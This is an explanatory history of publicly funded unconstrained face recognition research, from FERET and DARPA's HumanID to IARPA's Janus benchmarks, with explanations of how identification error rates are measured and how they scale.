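# Unconstrained face recognition research and the spread of face identification by governments

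## What unconstrained face recognition is and how its errors are counted

Face recognition software compares images of faces and gives each comparison a number for how alike the two faces are. Unconstrained face recognition works on images taken without control of pose, light, distance, expression or cooperation, such as a frame from a street camera or a face in the background of somebody else's video. In *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition*, Klare, Klein and colleagues took "unconstrained" to imply that a system identifies people whatever the lighting, sensor, compression, pose or expression, even with part of the face covered. They conceded that this may remain impossible in some cases for people as well as machines, for instance when most of the face is hidden or the image is very small.

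Three American agencies matter most in the history of face recognition. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Department of Commerce, tests face recognition software for free from developers anywhere in the world, using images it does not share with them. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is the country's main federal police agency and a large user of the software. IARPA and NIST often work together. For example, NIST's *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)* documents a contest that NIST ran for IARPA.

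### A passport photograph and a face in the street

In a passport photograph, the sitter must look into the lens under even light, with eyes open and nothing across the face. Police mugshots are nearly as controlled. The camera is about two metres away, and NIST notes that the subject has usually been told to look at it. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by the scientist who presents much of NIST's face testing, uses "capture envelope" to mean the conditions in which software can be expected to work. The talk gives tolerances of 5 degrees for turning the head left or right (yaw), 5 for tipping it up or down (pitch) and 8 for tilting it towards a shoulder (roll). Footage of a pedestrian taken from a lamp post falls outside most of these limits.

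Pose causes errors because a turned head shows the camera a different surface. At full profile, half the face is hidden, and the visible half has a different outline from the frontal photograph on file. If the camera is also raised, the head is rotated both sideways and vertically relative to the lens. Grother found that as yaw (the sideways turn of the head) increases, the software more often fails to match two images of the same person and more often matches images of two different people.

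The most obvious loss is resolution. A good mugshot from about 2010 had 6 million pixels and a passport chip image has about 0.3 million, while a distant face in video may cover 32 by 24 pixels, or 768 in total. Images this small can cause failures to match, but Grother shows that they can also produce high similarity scores between different people, and advises against giving them to the software at all. The high scores probably occur because so little detail remains that one tiny, blurred face resembles another.

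Movement and poor focus blur a face, and over hundreds of metres so does air of uneven temperature, which bends the light. Compression discards fine detail to save storage or bandwidth, but that detail helps distinguish similar faces. Masks, sunglasses and other people's heads hide whole regions of the face. Poor lighting affects dark-skinned people more. Grother, Ngan and Watson explain in *NIST Symposium* that dark skin reflects less light and many cameras record only 256 levels of brightness, so an underexposed photograph of a dark-skinned person can lose the information needed for recognition.

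Video has one advantage over a still photograph because it contains many frames, and one good frame may be enough for a match. Better software has also widened the range of conditions in which face recognition works. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency, a poor quality score did not always predict a failed match.

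### From picture to decision

Face recognition software works in a fixed order of steps, starting with detection. A detector searches the image, draws a box around each face and usually locates the eyes, so that the next step can rotate and scale the face to a standard position. Later steps cannot recover a face that the detector misses. Missed faces affect tests as well as products. Klare and colleagues complained that earlier collections of "wild" photographs held only faces that a common off-the-shelf detector, trained on nearly frontal views, had found, so the hardest poses were left out.

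In video, the software then tracks each person from frame to frame, so that a hundred views of one passer-by count as one person. Tracks break easily, for instance when somebody walks behind a pillar. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) describes a test in which developers may pick the clearest frames, try to restore poor ones or combine several.

Next, a neural network turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that represents it. Developers train the network on large numbers of labelled photographs until it produces similar lists for images of the same person and dissimilar lists for images of different people. Each developer makes templates in its own way, with no common standard, so an agency that buys new software has to remake every template from its stored photographs. A template may draw on one image or several of the same person. Agencies often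 have several, and Klare and colleagues give the example of the FBI's most wanted list, which carries more than one picture of each fugitive.

Comparing two templates is usually simple and fast, and it produces a similarity score. The score is not a probability, and scores from different products can't be compared directly. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from the French company IDEMIA scored the pair at 6803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from the American company Paravision scored it at 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high on the same software. A 2014 algorithm from NEC, the Japanese electronics company, scored the pair at 0.562. That number is higher than Paravision's, but the comparison failed, because about one in 500 pairs of different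 people would score as high on NEC's algorithm.

The threshold is the score above which the software reports a match. Grother and colleagues stress that the system's owner sets it to carry out a policy. A phone, a border gate and a police force can run the same algorithm at different thresholds and get very different proportions of false matches and missed matches.

### Searches that may contain strangers

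Verification is a one-to-one comparison that tests whether two images show the same person. A border gate does this when it compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip. The two possible errors are a false match, which accepts an impostor, and a false non-match, which rejects the rightful holder.

Identification is a one-to-many search. For example, a detective with an unknown face on film needs to know whether it matches anyone in a stored collection, and if so, whom. The collection of known faces is called the gallery, and the image or video of the unknown person is called the probe.

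Most of the difficulty in identifying a face comes from the possibility that the person is not in the gallery. If the person is certain to be there, the software only has to rank the right face first, however high or low its score. Testers summarise such searches by rank, usually as the share of probes whose true match came first. If the person may be missing, the search still ranks someone first, so the software must also decide whether that candidate is a good enough match. This requires a score threshold that separates true matches from lookalikes across sharp and blurred images, young and old faces, and every other variation in the collection.

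Grother and colleagues at NIST searched for the sister of their co-author Mei Ngan in a gallery of 12 million mugshots that included a photograph of Ngan but none of her sister. Ten algorithms ranked Ngan first, with weak scores. A high enough threshold would have suppressed this result, but a list without a threshold presents Ngan as the best candidate.

Police investigators commonly work from such lists. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, say eight, and a person looks through them. Grother points out that in this mode the software's false alarm rate for people outside the gallery is 100%, since every search returns somebody. Catching these errors is left to the human reviewer, who finds unfamiliar faces hard to compare and also makes false identifications. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* (2025) gives an accuracy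 of 99.93% for the company Keyless when poor webcam images were searched against 1.6 million good mugshots. That figure is the share of searches that ranked the right person first when that person was in the gallery, so it doesn't measure errors on people outside it.

Two error rates describe a search system that uses a threshold. The miss rate, which technical papers call the false negative identification rate (FNIR), is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person above the threshold. The false alarm rate, or false positive identification rate (FPIR), is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone above the threshold.

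Hom and colleagues explain how NIST counts misses and false alarms in video. In one illustration, a woman named Marcia crosses the scene, and the software breaks her track into three pieces and runs a search on each. At a threshold of 4.0, two of the searches fail and one returns her with a score of 4.498. NIST records a success because one recognition is enough. To count false alarms, NIST uses a gallery that holds none of the people on film. Each filmed person contributes at most one error, however many wrong names come up, and NIST divides the total by the number of people filmed. Klare and colleagues word their definition differently, as the fraction of comparisons between different people's faces that exceed the threshold. With a large gallery, the false alarm rate per search is much higher than the rate per comparison.

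Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate. If the threshold is high enough, the software reports nobody and so raises no false alarms. A miss rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate at which it was measured. In 2019 NIST reported that, with good portraits, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first among 12 million at a rate approaching 0.1%. For at least 5% of images, however, the top score was often too low to distinguish true matches from false ones, and a human had to decide. Grother and colleagues advise anyone who hears that an algorithm is "99.5% accurate" to ask at what rank, in how large a database and at what false alarm rate.

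### How the size of the gallery multiplies errors

Let *f* be the false match rate of a single comparison, the chance that two images of different people score above the threshold. Let *N* be the number of faces in the gallery. When a stranger's face goes in, each comparison comes out correctly with probability 1 − *f*. If the comparisons are independent, all *N* come out correctly with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. The chance of at least one false match, which is the false alarm rate of the search, is

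1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

According to Biometric Update, the default setting in NIST's verification test is *f* = 0.000001, or one in a million. At that setting, the formula gives a false alarm rate of about 1% for a gallery of 10,000 faces and about 70% for 1.2 million, and a false alarm is all but certain for 12 million. The setting is very strict for unlocking a phone but far too loose for searching a national database. When the product of *f* and *N* is small, the false alarm rate is close to that product, so a gallery ten times as large gives roughly ten times as many false alarms. To reduce the rate for 1.2 million faces to 1%, the false match rate of each comparison would have to fall to about one in 120 million.

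Some products offset this growth by adjusting their scores, for example by lowering a candidate's score when many other faces in the gallery also resemble the probe. The false alarm rate can then stay nearly flat as the gallery grows, but misses tend to rise instead.

Real comparisons are not independent either, most obviously between relatives. Grother notes that twins, triplets and other multiples made up 3.2% of US births in 2022, and identical twins can score as high as two photographs of one person. *f* also varies with sex, age and origin. With thresholds set for a false alarm rate of 0.2%, one algorithm in Grother's data raised a false alarm in about one search in 16 for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for eastern European men.

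### Ten wanted people in a crowd of 100,000

The number of false alarms grows with both the size of the gallery and the number of people searched. The number of people searched matters most in live face recognition, which several police forces now use to compare passers-by with a watch list. Suppose that 100,000 people pass a camera in a day and 10 of them are on the list. If the software misses 5% of listed people, it catches 9 or 10 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,990 people, it produces about 1,000 false alerts.

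| False alarm rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000 | 9 or 10 | about 99% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 9 or 10 | about 91% |

A vendor could truthfully say that the first system handles 99% of strangers and 95% of wanted people correctly, but an officer acting on its alerts would still stop the wrong person about 99 times in 100. Strangers outnumber wanted people by ten thousand to one, so the 1% of strangers it wrongly flags far outnumber the 95% of wanted people it correctly identifies.

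The table also makes the stricter setting look better than it would be in practice, because it holds the miss rate at 5% even though a higher threshold misses more true matches. If the miss rate rose to 20%, the same day would produce 8 true alerts and about 100 false ones, and the system would miss two wanted people. Whether the stricter setting is better depends on what an alert leads to and how much an officer checks before acting on it.

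An operator can count only some of these errors in the field. A proper check will reveal a false alert, but there is no record of a wanted person whom the system misses. Grother and colleagues make the same point about operational tests in general, in which the tester does not know who the impostors are and may never find out. Miss rates therefore come mostly from benchmarks, which are shared sets of images with fixed test rules, or from trials with volunteers whose identities the testers know.

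### Posed photographs in 2026

On posed photographs the best software now makes very few errors of either kind. *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (ID Tech Wire, 2024) gave NEC's algorithm a miss rate of 0.15% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one against 12 million people. It also reported more than 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in searches of border photographs against visa pictures. The announcement gives no absolute error rates, but *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps between vendors are closing.

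In a gallery of 1.6 million, at a false alarm rate of 1%, the miss rate of one American developer, Rank One Computing, fell from 31% in 2018 to under 0.3% in 2023, according to Grother and colleagues. Some of the improvement carries over to bad images. For the June 2026 talk, Grother placed his own 2004 portrait among 12 million others. Ten algorithms found it immediately from a photograph in shadow, one with the head pitched 55 degrees and one in full profile. With one further photograph, all ten failed to place the portrait in the first fifty results. Grother attributes the remaining errors to very poor image quality, long ageing, injury and the changing faces of children. Recognition is still much harder in footage of people who aren't paying attention to the camera. In NIST's 2024 video test, the best software missed 20% of the people in news footage, searching a gallery of only 935.

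## The first publicly funded programmes, 1993–2013

Before 1993 nobody could say which face recognition software worked best, because no two groups tested on the same faces. Papers often reported more than 95% correct recognition, but each laboratory photographed its own volunteers in conditions that suited its own method. Most collections held fewer than 50 people. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had about 7,500 images, but in every one the subject faced the camera under controlled light, with the eyes in the same position in the frame.

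In September 1993 the US Department of Defense started the Face Recognition Technology programme (FERET), which paid for new software, a shared collection of photographs, and tests. *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* (Phillips, Rauss and Der, 1996) gives the programme's mission as developing face recognition to assist security, intelligence and law enforcement staff. The department's Counterdrug Technology Development Program provided the money through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds advanced military research. The Army Research Laboratory managed the work and ran the tests.

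### What FERET set out to do

Defense and police staff chose five of 24 proposals for software development. The winners were MIT, Rutgers University, the University of Southern California (USC), the University of Illinois and The Analytic Science Company. Three kept their contracts after the first year. George Mason University held a separate contract to collect photographs.

The Army researchers suggested that police could search a mug book with a surveillance photograph or an artist's sketch, and that licensing offices could look for people who held several driving licences. They also suggested that cameras could watch airports and border crossings for particular people, or log each appearance of the same person in surveillance video. Recognising people who do not cooperate was therefore a stated aim from the programme's first year. In mug-book searches, the software would show an officer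 perhaps 20 similar faces and leave the final decision to the officer, much as police candidate lists work now.

The photographs were very different from surveillance footage. Volunteers signed a release, took off their glasses and posed in front of a roll of neutral-coloured paper. A photographer took at least five views on 35 mm film, from full face to profile, while an assistant told the volunteer which mark on the wall to look at. Staff set up the equipment again for each session, so the light varied a little, and the researchers called the conditions "relatively unconstrained". Some people raised questions about the mix of ages, races and sexes among the volunteers, but the researchers set these aside because they considered a large number of people more important at that stage.

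By July 1996 the FERET collection held 14,126 images of 1,199 people, according to *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Moon and colleagues, 1998). Many volunteers returned for a second sitting, some more than two years after the first. The Army laboratory gave developers part of the collection and held back the rest for testing. At first it shared images only with researchers in the United States, because of legal questions about people's rights to pictures of their own faces. NIST distributes a later public release, the *color FERET Database*, to researchers.

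### What the FERET tests showed

For the first test, in August 1994, government staff took the images to each developer on computer tape, watched the software process them and took the tapes away. They gave the files random numbers so that no program could match faces by file name. They also reversed the contrast of the clothing in some pictures to check that the software was not using clothes to identify people.

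The test had three parts. In the main one, developers searched a gallery of 317 people. The second measured false alarms in a model of an airport search for terrorist suspects, with a gallery of 25 and 204 probes of people outside it. The third compared faces at different angles. Phillips and colleagues described it only as a baseline for future work, because turned heads were outside the scope of the programme.

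Later rounds used larger galleries. The table gives the highest share of probes for which fully automatic software ranked the right person first, as Phillips, Moon and colleagues reported.

| Test | People in gallery | Probe from the same sitting | Probe from another day |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1994 | 317 | 78% | not reported |
| March 1995 | 831 | 93% | 57–58% |
| September 1996 | 1,196 | 87% | 51% |
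| March 1997 | 1,196 | 95% | 57–58% |

The middle column shows quick progress on probes taken in the same session as the gallery picture. By 1997 the best software found 95% of people in a gallery nearly four times the size of the first. These probes showed people with the same hair, light and camera as in the gallery picture, and differed mainly in expression. With a photograph from another day, the best program still failed on more than four people in ten, and USC's score did not change in two years. Probes taken at least a year before or after the gallery picture gave the worst results.

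Scores also depended heavily on who was in the gallery. When the testers split the collection into separate galleries of 200 people, the average score on photographs from another day ranged from 24% to 69%. Two galleries with nearly the same average gap between photographs, about ten months, produced scores of 24% and 52%. A single accuracy figure from one collection was therefore a poor guide to performance elsewhere. The scores also did not measure false alarms, because everyone searched for was in the gallery.

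FERET also drew in companies. *Vision system finds faces in a crowd* (Laser Focus World, November 1996) reported that FaceIt, made by the New Jersey company Visionics, had won the government's competition. Phillips and colleagues did not list Visionics among the developers in the 1996–97 round, so FaceIt probably won an earlier test that the Army laboratory ran for outside groups.

### From research tests to vendor tests

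FERET ended in 1997, and its images and reports passed to NIST. By then companies were selling face recognition products, and the government wanted to know how well they worked. In May and June 2000 the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) compared leading commercial systems. The Defense Department's counterdrug office, DARPA and the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Department of Justice, funded it. This time the test included turned heads, and vendors searched a gallery of 200 frontal photographs using pictures of the same people turned by 15, 25, 40 and 60 degrees.

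The USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, required the next evaluation. Route Fifty's *Who is It?* (2002) reported that 14 vendors had signed up by the end of May 2002. The sponsors now included the FBI and the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers. According to *Human ID at a Distance (HumanID)*, a page on DARPA's work by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the results were also meant to inform the design of the US border entry and exit system. NIST's testing had begun as a way to compare laboratories, and within a decade it was helping agencies decide what to build and buy.

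The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) summarised the findings of the two vendor tests. Commercial systems could recognise faces in frontal still pictures such as mugshots, but fell short in "unstructured outdoor environments", which the department considered critical for military and intelligence use.

### Human Identification at a Distance

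DARPA had already begun to work on the outdoor problem. *Agency aims to ID from afar* (Daukantas, 1999) reported a September 1999 conference talk by David Gunning, a DARPA programme manager, on a newly approved study called Human Identification at a Distance, or HumanID. Gunning's main example was a terrorist who visits a building several times to plan an attack. A computer could automatically log repeat visitors and pick out known or suspected criminals, tasks that guards watching video did badly. Gunning admitted that identification at a distance did not work well on people walking around casually and not posing.

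Under the plan, the system would first pick out a distant figure by build and gait. As the person came closer, it would add the face and the heat pattern of the blood vessels beneath the skin at middle range, then the voice, the iris and possibly body odour at close range.

By 2002 Jonathon Phillips, who had run the FERET tests for the Army and then moved to NIST, was managing HumanID (Route Fifty, *DARPA's goal is 'total information awareness'*, 2002). HumanID also helped pay for both vendor tests. The same small group of officials therefore linked the test sets, the vendor evaluations and the new research on identification at a distance.

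The Department of Defense told Congress in 2003 that the goal was to identify uncooperative people, who might be in disguise or in a group, at any time of day or night and in all weather. The system would have to recognise each person as a unique individual, though not necessarily by name. The target range was up to 500 feet (about 150 metres). Most face recognition at the time worked best at under 10 feet, indoors, on people who faced the camera.

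HumanID produced a camera system that detected people between 20 and 150 feet away and then zoomed in on their faces. It also supported three-dimensional morphable models, which fit an adjustable model of a head to a flat photograph so that software can allow for the angle of the face. The department said these had "greatly increased" the ability to recognise faces not seen from the front. Six universities tested whether gait identifies people, and concluded that it might strengthen face recognition. Other groups worked on reading a cooperative person's iris from 10 metres and on picking out individuals by radar in a crowd of fewer than 100. The researchers recorded only volunteers' faces and movements, and stored the recordings without names.

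The department reported only one error figure, a 50% cut in errors over two years, and it was for frontal indoor photographs, the easier problem. It gave no miss rate or false alarm rate for the long-range camera. It said that improvements in face recognition algorithms were passing into the next generation of commercial products, which would be an early case of public research reaching the market, but it named no product.

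### Total Information Awareness and the decision of 2003

In January 2002 DARPA moved HumanID into a new Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral. The office's central project was Total Information Awareness (TIA), a prototype network that analysts would use to search large databases for signs of terrorist planning, such as suspicious purchases of airline tickets. Critics feared that it would let the government examine the private records of ordinary Americans.

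Official descriptions of the link between HumanID and TIA differ. In March 2003, the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* quoted DARPA's budget papers for that year, which listed HumanID among the efforts whose technology TIA would integrate. Two months later, the Department of Defense told Congress that HumanID was older than TIA and had no specific technology to pass to it "at this time", but might later supply it with sensor data if the research succeeded. Both accounts can be true, since DARPA could have planned to integrate the technology before any was ready. But the department wrote its account after a public outcry, when it had reason to play down the link. Neither account describes a HumanID camera in use with TIA.

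The strongest argument for HumanID was that it could protect soldiers and bases. The department was working with the Navy on a trial to guard ships in port, with Bahrain as the site of most interest. People who approach a warship there have little claim to anonymity, but privacy groups were concerned about the technology's use elsewhere. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued that a national identification system would have given such a project an easy way to track individuals across many sources of information. The department itself listed HumanID among the programmes that "would raise serious issues about privacy" if agencies applied them to data on Americans.

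Early in 2003, on a proposal by Senator Ron Wyden, Congress threatened to cut off TIA's money unless the administration explained the programme within 90 days, which is why the department wrote its May report. In September Congress ended the funding. Section 8131 of the *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), printed in the Congressional Record, barred spending on TIA, its components and any successor, with an exception for certain foreign intelligence tools. The members who negotiated the final bill also ordered the Information Awareness Office to close at once. They allowed DARPA to continue only listed projects from the office on disease surveillance, war games and language technology, which did not include HumanID.

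The decision had little effect on HumanID, because DARPA had already spent most of the programme's money, including $16.7 million in 2002 and $11.1 million in 2003, and had planned a last $4.3 million for 2004. The greater loss was its planned successor, Next-Generation Face Recognition, for which the department had budgeted about $17 million over 2004 and 2005. That programme would have built software to cope with changes in age, pose, light and expression, and tested it on databases of at least a million people. IARPA took up much the same problem eleven years later in its Janus programme.

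There is little sign that Congress objected to face recognition in particular. The negotiators wrote only that they were concerned about the office's activities. Wyden told Government Executive that another part of TIA, a website for betting on terrorist strikes, had been an additional reason to press on (*Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, 2003). Congress passed no general ban on face recognition research, and other agencies continued to fund it.

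### Grants from the National Institute of Justice

According to its *History of NIJ Support for Face Recognition Technology* (2020), the National Institute of Justice, one of these agencies, first funded face recognition in 1996 and has awarded dozens of grants worth millions of dollars in total. The earliest grants had narrow purposes. A 1998 grant paid for software to find missing and exploited children on the internet, and in 2002 a jail in Prince George's County, Maryland, began to use face recognition to check its 300 or more employees in and out.

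In 2006 the institute gave USC a grant to recognise people at a distance who were not cooperating. The researchers built a three-dimensional model of each face from video, which in principle lets software compare two faces filmed from any angle. The method worked at 3 to 9 metres, less than a fifteenth of HumanID's target distance. In its 2008 report, the USC team cautioned that comparing two of these models was not quite as accurate as comparing two ordinary photographs.

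Carnegie Mellon University developed the face recognition software Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition, or PittPatt, in 2004 with federal funds. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies each adapted it to their needs, and the institute describes it as "a form of community property for agency use". It is the period's clearest documented case of publicly funded face recognition research passing directly to such agencies. The institute does not name the agencies or say what they used the software for, so its practical effect is unknown. William Ford, a science adviser at the institute, recalled that face matching at the time was "well down on the curve in terms of not doing well".

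The Tactical Identification System (TACIDS) let police officers use face recognition on patrol. The Automated Regional Justice Information System, which coordinated the project, received the grant in 2007 and reported in 2012. Officers from 82 local, state and federal agencies could photograph a person they had stopped or arrested who had no identity document, and compare the picture with nearly 1.4 million booking photographs. TACIDS was an early system of the same kind as Mobile Fortify, the phone application that US immigration officers use today.

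Faces are much easier to identify in an officer's phone photographs than in footage from a camera on a lamp post. The subject is within arm's reach and usually facing the officer, so the photograph is closer to a mugshot. The size of the gallery makes the task harder. At a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, the formula in the previous section gives a 75% chance that a search of 1.4 million faces returns at least one wrong match for someone who is not among them. The institute gives no error rates for TACIDS, so the actual chance could be higher or lower. The officer had to treat the result as a lead and check it.

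### Labeled Faces in the Wild

Academic researchers turned to uncontrolled photographs in 2007, when a group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst published Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people, taken from the web. The photographs show politicians, athletes and actors at press conferences and on the street, in whatever light was available and without direction from researchers. Unlike the FERET volunteers, these people had not signed a release.

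In the standard test for Labeled Faces in the Wild, software must decide whether two photographs show the same person. The test has 6,000 pairs in ten equal groups, and half the pairs in each group match, so guessing would score 50%. Developers tune their software on nine groups and test it on the tenth, repeat this until each group has served once as the test, and average the results. The test was simple to run and gave every laboratory a single score to beat, which helps to explain its popularity.

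The test measures verification, so a good score on it can be misleading about searches. A few years later, Klare and colleagues put the state of the art on such collections at about 99% of matching pairs accepted, with 1% of non-matching pairs wrongly accepted. That false match rate is very high for a search. With a gallery of only 100 people, about 63% of strangers would set off a false alarm.

The choice of photographs was a further problem. The Massachusetts group found the faces in the news pictures with the Viola-Jones detector, the free, fast, off-the-shelf program that Klare and colleagues complained about. The detector was trained on nearly frontal faces, so software could approach a perfect score without being tested on the hardest poses. YouTube Faces, a later set, used 3,425 videos of 1,595 people but also had a limited range of poses.

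The benchmark differed from street-camera use in two ways, the missing poses and the form of the test. Klare and colleagues thought the missing poses mattered more, and concluded that accuracy on faces the detector could not find was unknown. They had an interest in this argument because they were presenting a replacement benchmark that IARPA had funded. But their point about the detector follows from how the pictures were collected, and anyone can check it by looking through them.

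### What researchers believed by 2013

By 2013 most specialists thought that recognition from posed photographs was close to workable. The published error rate closest in date comes from NIST's 2014 test, in which the best algorithms failed about 4% of the time, according to the National Institute of Justice. That was accurate enough to produce leads for investigators, though a police force running thousands of searches would still see errors every day. In the earlier FERET tests, the best software had failed more than 40% of the time on photographs taken on a different day, with a gallery of about 1,200. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different images and scoring.

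NIST staff later called the gradual progress of 2010 to 2013 "evolution" and said deep neural networks brought a "revolution" over the next five years. By 2018 the 4% failure rate had fallen to 0.2%.

Nobody made a similar claim for street video. Klare and colleagues judged the software of the time equal to humans on frontal photographs of cooperative people, and almost equal on the nearly frontal faces of Labeled Faces in the Wild. They judged that it could not consistently detect faces across the full range of poses and lighting, and could not recognise them. Software still missed many people in NIST's 2024 video test, so a 2013 system watching a street would probably have missed far more.

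## The Janus programme, 2014–2020: methods, test sets and results

On 13 June 2013, two months after the Boston Marathon bombing, IARPA briefed researchers on Janus, a new face recognition programme. Its manager, Mark Burge, used the bombing investigation as an example. Police had thousands of images from phones, surveillance cameras and runners' head cameras, and their commissioner intended to go through every frame of every video. In *Janus Proposers' Day*, Burge (2013) argued that software could not yet take over such work because it performed best on frontal photographs taken for identification.

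Security Magazine reported that IARPA planned to run Janus for four years from April 2014. The programme did start in 2014, but IARPA gives its end date as July 2020. At least part of the extra time went on preparing the software for users. The University of Maryland, one of the contractors, delivered its final research report in July 2018, and IARPA then funded five further tasks there, according to *Accelerating Image Recognition Using High Performance Computing* (Adams, Chellappa, Barton and colleagues, 2023).

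### What IARPA asked for

In 2013 software usually picked the clearest frame of a video and compared it with each mugshot in the gallery. Burge objected that this wastes most of the video. People who walk past a camera turn their heads and pass through light and shade, so one frame may show a cheek or an ear that another hides. In *Janus*, its public summary of the programme, IARPA asked teams to abandon the "single best frame approach" and combine every available photograph and video of a person into one template that could cope with ageing and changes in pose, illumination and expression.

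Burge also required that the template's size not grow with the number of pictures, which ruled out storing every frame. Search time could grow only with the logarithm of the number of people in the gallery, so a search of a million people would take about twice as long as a search of a thousand. Teams had to be able to add a new picture to an existing template and to search with part of a face.

The software would advise an analyst, who would make the decision. It had to show how uncertain a match was and give reasons. Burge gave the example "a close match, but the nose is completely wrong".

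Film studios could already film an actor with more than a hundred carefully placed cameras, build a detailed model of the face and render it from any angle. Burge hoped Janus could borrow from this approach but build the model from whatever pictures existed. He told teams they did not have to use a three-dimensional head, however, and IARPA loosened the rules further that December. IARPA's *Janus Program Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2013) allowed 32 megabytes of storage per person but applied the limit to the total, so data on 500 people could share 16 gigabytes and systems did not need a separate model for each person.

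Burge presented these targets for the three phases:

| | Phase 1 (18 months) | Phase 2 (18 months) | Phase 3 (12 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 or more | 2,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
| Hours of video and photographs | tens | hundreds | thousands |
| Matching pairs accepted | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| False match rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Right person on the candidate list | 95% in the top 10 | 95% in the top 10 | 95% in the top 20 |

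The formal solicitation could still change these figures, but they fit a later account by one contractor. In USC Viterbi's *Teaching a Computer to Recognize Bill Clinton*, the USC team described a first phase with 500 people and said it expected the next phase to have 2,000 people and an accuracy requirement ten times stricter.

The final target would have suited an analyst reviewing a candidate list much better than an automatic alarm. At a false match rate of 0.01%, a search of 10,000 people has a 63% chance of producing a match for someone who is not among them.

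IARPA names four prime contractors: SRI International, a research institute in California; Systems & Technology Research, a defence contractor in Massachusetts; the University of Maryland; and USC, which had taken part in FERET twenty years earlier. USC came closest to Burge's original picture. Its software located 68 landmarks on a face and used them to digitally turn a profile towards the camera, a step called frontalization. The team said the best commercial systems scored about 50% on uncontrolled photographs when the project began, and its own reached 89% two years later. It gave no false match rate with either figure, so they are hard to compare with other results. Wael Abd-Almageed, the technical lead, expected the government to use such software for security, perhaps at airports, but said the researchers' job was "to get it to work".

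### The Janus benchmarks

IARPA needed test pictures as difficult as those analysts faced. Noblis, a Virginia government contractor that also advised IARPA on the research proposals, led the work on three benchmarks. Each later benchmark added people and pictures to the previous one.

| Benchmark | Year | People | Still photographs with faces | Videos | Pairs of different people in the main verification test |
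|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 2015 | 500 | 5,712 | 2,085 | 10,000 in each of ten rounds |
| IJB-B | 2017 | 1,845 | 11,754 | 7,011 | 8 million |
| IJB-C | 2018 | 3,531 | about 21,300 | 11,779 | 15.6 million |

For IJB-A, Klare and colleagues first chose people from many parts of the world, such as the Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe. Staff searched the web for pictures and videos of each person under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone redistribute a work if they credit its maker. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then drew a box around every face, with at least five workers marking each image. Other workers picked out the right person and marked the eyes and the base of the nose, and analysts checked the results. The process took about 1.5 million annotations.

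Drawing the boxes by hand removed the bias of earlier collections, which contained only faces that the Viola-Jones detector could find. Klare and colleagues ran that detector on their new pictures, and it found 37% of the faces when allowed one false detection per ten images and 17% when allowed one per hundred. This confirmed that the earlier sets had left out most of the difficult cases. IJB-A still excluded faces less than 36 pixels across.

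The tests were also closer to real searches than those in Labeled Faces in the Wild. In each of ten rounds, developers could train on 333 people and had to test on the other 167. Klare and colleagues left 55 of the 167 out of the gallery, so the software had to recognise when a person was absent. For verification, they paired people only with others of the same sex and similar skin colour, which made false matches more likely.

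IJB-A was too small to measure rare errors. A false match rate of 0.01% on 10,000 pairs means a single wrong pair, so one chance resemblance can change the result. In *IARPA Janus Benchmark-B Face Dataset*, Whitelam, Taborsky and colleagues (2017) gave this as a reason for the larger second set, IJB-B. They also added about 10,000 pictures with no face, to catch detectors that report faces where there are none, and a test in which software groups unnamed pictures by person. They modelled the tests on practical uses that included searching surveillance video and identifying people at an access point.

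IJB-C put more emphasis on partly hidden faces (Maze, Adams and colleagues, 2018, *IARPA Janus Benchmark-C*). It also tested the whole process from raw image to identification, so a face the detector missed counted against the system. NIST lists 138,000 face images and 11,000 videos. Most of the images are single frames from the videos, and only about 21,300 are separate photographs.

A fourth set, IJB-S (2018), consists of surveillance footage of staged scenes at a Defense Department training site. The researchers knew the identities of all 202 people filmed.

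### How the University of Maryland's system worked

Ranjan, Bansal and colleagues (2018) described Maryland's Janus-funded system at the end of the main research contract, in *A Fast and Accurate System for Face Detection, Identification, and Verification*.

The process starts with a face detector. It resizes the image so that the shorter side measures 512 pixels, then looks for faces in a single pass that takes about a tenth of a second. The detector tests boxes of twelve sizes, from about 11 pixels to 512, and can find faces as small as 8 pixels. Tiny faces contain little detail, so the network also uses the area around them, where a neck or shoulders make a face more likely. Maryland ran a standard detector alongside its own to catch faces that either one missed.

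*Unconstrained Still/Video-Based Face Verification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen, Ranjan and colleagues, 2016) described how an earlier version tracked people through video. It ran the detector on every fifth frame, followed each face through the frames between, and joined broken tracks.

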